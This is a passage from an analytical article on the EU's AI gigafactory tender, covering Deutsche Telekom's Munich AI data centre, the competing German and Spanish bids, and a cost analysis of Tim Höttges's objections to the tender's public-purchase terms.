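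Sales in Munich can't establish how many more such customers there are. Under the same assumption of two H100s per chip, a full-size medium gigafactory would have nearly four times the capacity that Telekom sold in its first nine months. Customers who already rent chips in Munich won't necessarily rent more in a second centre, and Abolhassan's figure of six or seven floors is a sales forecast rather than a count of contracts. Still, the Munich sales are firmer evidence of demand than the EU's 2025 call produced.

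The Munich facility is best described as a step because of the experience it gave Telekom. In November 2025 Höttges said that Telekom was "testing the waters" to see whether it could compete in the market for AI data centres. A year later the company had rebuilt a site, put thousands of chips into operation and learned which ones customers wanted. Abolhassan found that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them asked whether Telekom could fill the centre and earn the money back. Abolhassan called this "sales work", and few other European companies that might want to run a gigafactory have had to do it for a site with 10,000 AI chips.

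Not all of the experience would transfer to a gigafactory. Telekom started with a building that had already housed a data centre, while a gigafactory would probably need a new building with a much larger power connection. Some of the experience also belongs to Polarise, which built much of the technical infrastructure and can apply what it learned to other projects, such as the Czech one near Prague.

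## Why German companies bid separately, and what Telekom objected to

Germany's big technology companies first considered applying for a gigafactory together, as a kind of "Deutschland AG", an old nickname for the close ties between the country's large banks and industrial groups. The plan failed, partly because SAP and Siemens were very hesitant to express an interest, according to the dpa report *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* in Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

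Their hesitation is understandable. SAP supplies a software platform for the Munich facility and Siemens rents chips there, but other companies take the main risk of chips standing idle. If someone else built a gigafactory, SAP and Siemens could have the same arrangement there. The hesitation was a serious loss for the companies that did want to build one, because SAP and Siemens could have brought customers as well as money.

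Companies could also easily apply alone in the informal call of 2025 because an expression of interest was not binding. When the tender opened in July 2026, dpa listed several separate German contenders: Telekom, Schwarz Digits, Ionos with the construction group Hochtief, and smaller companies such as Impossible Cloud and Blue Swan.

Spain managed to form a single consortium, which Germany did not. The consortium's members are the national government, the government of Catalonia, the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, and they want to build a large gigafactory, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

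The German government had few ways to bring its companies together once the EU was preparing the tender. EuroHPC JU told member states not to discuss future bids with particular consortia, although they could hold consultations open to everyone. States also have no say in the evaluation. The tender allows public bodies to join a consortium, as the Spanish government has done, but the German government would have had to choose among several companies that all wanted its support.

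Separate bids give Germany several chances to win, since EuroHPC ranks all the bids in each size class by score. They also mean that one failed partnership doesn't end every German bid. But the German bidders need many of the same customers, and a carmaker that signs letters of intent with three of them will still rent the chips only once.

### The German contenders

Schwarz Digits is the IT arm of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. It may therefore have a large customer in its own group. Impossible Cloud is from Hamburg and Blue Swan is from Bavaria. The dpa report does not list partners, sites or sizes for these three projects.

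A week after the tender opened, Polarise, Telekom's partner in Munich, announced in a press release that it intended to bid as part of a consortium and was open to partners (Polarise, 2026). It has two prepared sites in Bavaria and a possible third in North Rhine-Westphalia. It cited the Munich facility in the Tucherpark and a site in Oslo as proof of its experience, so Polarise and Telekom could both cite the Munich facility in competing bids. They could still bid together, since neither has named its partners.

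EuroHPC JU requires projects in both size classes to have one site with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents by the end of phase two. If all of a project's sites are in one country, the EU buys access time only from the largest. Polarise's chief executive, Michel Boutouil, was therefore too generous when he praised the tender for favouring a network of sites, which he calls a "gigagrid", over single large ones. A consortium may, however, start at one site and move the EU's purchases to another in phase two if it justifies the change and the second site reaches full size. This could suit a company with two sites in Bavaria.

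Polarise said it would continue with its own projects whatever happened in the tender. It has also signed up to take capacity from the planned Czech gigafactory, as Sedlák reported, so it could benefit from the programme even if no German project wins.

Hochtief, based in Essen, has had the most trouble keeping its partners. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 20 October that Hochtief was preparing its own bid for a large gigafactory, talking to the telecoms company Vodafone and looking at several sites. Hochtief's parent company, ACS, is part of the Spanish consortium, and the tender rules require parent and subsidiary to prepare their bids completely independently.

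On 3 December, Handelsblatt cited three insiders as saying that Vodafone and Ionos had left Hochtief's planned consortium, according to a report by Unternehmen-Heute that day. The Unternehmen-Heute report gives no reasons for the withdrawal. All three companies declined to comment, and it is unclear whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

Hochtief can build a data centre, but a gigafactory operator also has to sell computing and finished AI services. Ionos already runs a cloud and Vodafone sells to businesses, so without them Hochtief needs new partners who can do both. Vodafone and Ionos may have left because they disliked the terms of the tender, but they could just as well have disagreed with Hochtief about money or found a better project.

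### Who has actually bid

EuroHPC has not published a list of bidders, and nobody outside the process seems to know who has bid. The deadline for large sites moved again at the end of November, from 3 December to 30 December. Medium sites have until 4 February 2027, and neither deadline has passed.

It is therefore not public whether Telekom has submitted a bid. The company probably had not bid by 9 November, when it said it had not yet decided to invest.

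According to El Derecho, EuroHPC granted the latest extension to give bidders, rather than governments, more time to prepare. That suggests at least some of the companies were not ready, though it doesn't show whether they were short of time, customers or money. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

### What Höttges objected to

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said he was "somewhat disappointed" with the EU tender when explaining what was holding his company back, Bernhard reported. He was speaking on 9 November at the press conference where Telekom announced the Munich expansion.

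Höttges said the original plan had been for 30 to 35% utilisation, apparently meaning the share of a gigafactory that public customers would use. But he said this applied only to the computing part, so the real figure would be 10 to 15% at most. Operators would also have to keep 60% of their capacity available for the public sector, which would leave them paying for idle chips. Telekom's investors could not finance that at present.

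He did not blame the electricity supply or the site, which he would like to be in Bavaria. When the financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung asked how much he wanted a gigafactory, he said Germany definitely needed one or more, but Telekom did not. He said Telekom wanted one for Germany's sake, and if it could make money from it.

His colleague Ferri Abolhassan was much more confident about demand in Munich that day. The two views are compatible, because Telekom can expect to fill a few more floors there and still doubt that it could fill a centre with several times the capacity.

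### How 34% could become 10 to 15%

Höttges's first figure is easy to trace, since the EU and the states together can buy access time worth up to 34% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU told prospective bidders that the EU and the states would receive a percentage of total computing capacity for five years. A company could easily have concluded that public bodies would use about a third of the chips.

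However, the computing infrastructure is only part of a gigafactory's cost. It includes the chips, storage, network, racks, software, and the cooling and power systems that serve the racks, but not the building, the site's general utilities, electricity, staff or interest.

Höttges's second figure is probably the same public money as a share of all these costs. This is an inference from the tender documents, and Telekom has not published such a calculation. For 34% of the computing cost to equal 10 to 15% of the total, computing would have to make up about 29 to 44% of the total.

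The table shows what this would mean for a medium site that receives the maximum €1 billion in public purchases over both phases and spends the necessary €2.9 billion on computing infrastructure.

| Total cost of the site | Share spent on computing infrastructure | Share covered by public purchases |
|---|---|---|
| €2.9 billion (computing only) | 100% | 34% |
| €4 billion | 74% | 25% |
| €5 billion | 59% | 20% |
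| €6.7 billion | 44% | 15% |
| €10 billion | 29% | 10% |

EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion to develop, deploy and operate. At that cost, the public purchases would cover 20 to 25%, clearly more than Höttges said. But the estimate is a minimum, and the total would be much higher if the €5 billion pays only for construction.

Suppose that it does, that the site uses 120 megawatts around the clock at €100 per megawatt-hour, and that the consortium pays 7% interest a year on €3.5 billion. Over five years, electricity would cost about €0.5 billion and interest about €1.2 billion. These would bring the total to €6.7 billion, excluding staff costs, and the public share would be 15%. So the upper end of Höttges's range is plausible with ordinary assumptions. The lower end requires a total of €10 billion, which is hard to reach at a medium site unless the consortium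 builds far beyond the minimum.

A share of the costs can also differ from utilisation. The two are equal if the centre is always full and the public buyers pay exactly the average cost of the chips they use. If they negotiate a discount, they get more chips for the same money. Utilisation then looks better, but the operator earns nothing extra and has fewer chips left to sell. Investors should therefore care more about the €1 billion than about any of the percentages.

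Even the €1 billion is worth less than it seems, because the public buyers pay in instalments. At 7% interest, five equal payments, one at the end of each year, are worth about €820 million at the start of the first year. EuroHPC JU had said before the tender that the value of the purchases would take a project's cost of capital into account, which would have made up for the wait. But a project that already receives the tender's maximum gets nothing extra for the wait.

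### Where the 60% might come from

Höttges also objected that public bodies would pay for 15% of the capacity while the operator had to keep 60% free for them. If this were right, it would be the more serious of his two objections, because 45% of the chips would earn nothing. No sensible investor would finance that, so it would be a strange condition for a programme that depends on private money.

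The parts of the tender specifications on public purchases and minimum requirements contain no such reserve. They do include a 60% figure, but it is the managed platform's share of the public bodies' initial purchase at a large gigafactory and does not cover the rest of the centre.

Höttges may have confused the two, or he may have meant a different provision, for example in the detailed contract terms. One rule in the specifications could leave some chips idle. When a public buyer has an exceptionally large job, such as training a very large model, the operator should give it priority and provide the necessary chips in one block. To free that block, the operator might have to turn away other customers for a while. But EuroHPC JU asks for this only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement, so the rule does not amount to a standing reserve of 60%.

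Neither the Commission nor EuroHPC appears to have answered Höttges publicly. A clarification would help every bidder, since a misunderstanding about 60% of the capacity could determine whether a bank lends.

### A reliable customer, but a small one

EuroHPC describes the same public purchases much more favourably. In the tender, as quoted by Open Future, it promises operators "exceptional revenue predictability". At the launch, EuroHPC JU (2026) said the public money would significantly reduce the risk of the necessary investment.

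The contract is predictable, and a bank should be willing to lend against most of its income. But for a medium site that costs €5 billion, that loan would still leave more than €4 billion to raise against expected income from other customers.

Phase two makes those other customers more important. When a medium site triples in size, public purchases grow too, but the consortium still has to fill most of the new capacity itself. It also can't stay small if demand is disappointing. In its answers before the tender, EuroHPC JU said that a consortium that failed to carry out the full agreed project would probably face penalties or lose its contract.

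Höttges is right about his main point, that the public purchases leave the operator to fill most of a gigafactory's capacity. But he was speaking several weeks before the first deadline, when a likely bidder has good reason to complain about the terms. Outsiders can't check his statement that investors won't finance the project, because Telekom has not said who the investors are or what terms they would accept.

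### What Berlin and Bavaria can do

Unternehmen-Heute reports that the German government wants at least one of the gigafactories to be in Germany. The government was already pressing for this on the day the tender opened, according to the headline of the news report *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026).

Germany has promised to help pay for a winning site on its territory, whether the bidder is Telekom, Schwarz Digits or another company. The federal government can't make its funding depend on the region, because EuroHPC JU requires a state to pay wherever in the country the winning site is. If no German project wins, Germany doesn't have to pay for a site in another country, though it may still buy computing time from one.

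Bavaria has a good chance of being involved if a German project wins. Höttges would prefer to build there, Polarise has two sites there and Blue Swan is Bavarian. The state's premier, Markus Söder, praised the Munich facility for needing no state funds, but an EU gigafactory would need them. Part of the German share may come from a regional budget, as long as the national government guarantees it, so Bavaria could contribute.

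EuroHPC JU's guidance before the tender capped national contributions at 17%, the same as the EU's, so answering Höttges with a larger subsidy would not be simple. Federal and Bavarian authorities could help more by renting chips for their own work at market prices, as a public university already does in Munich. A ministry with a real use for the chips would help an operator worried about utilisation as much as a carmaker would.
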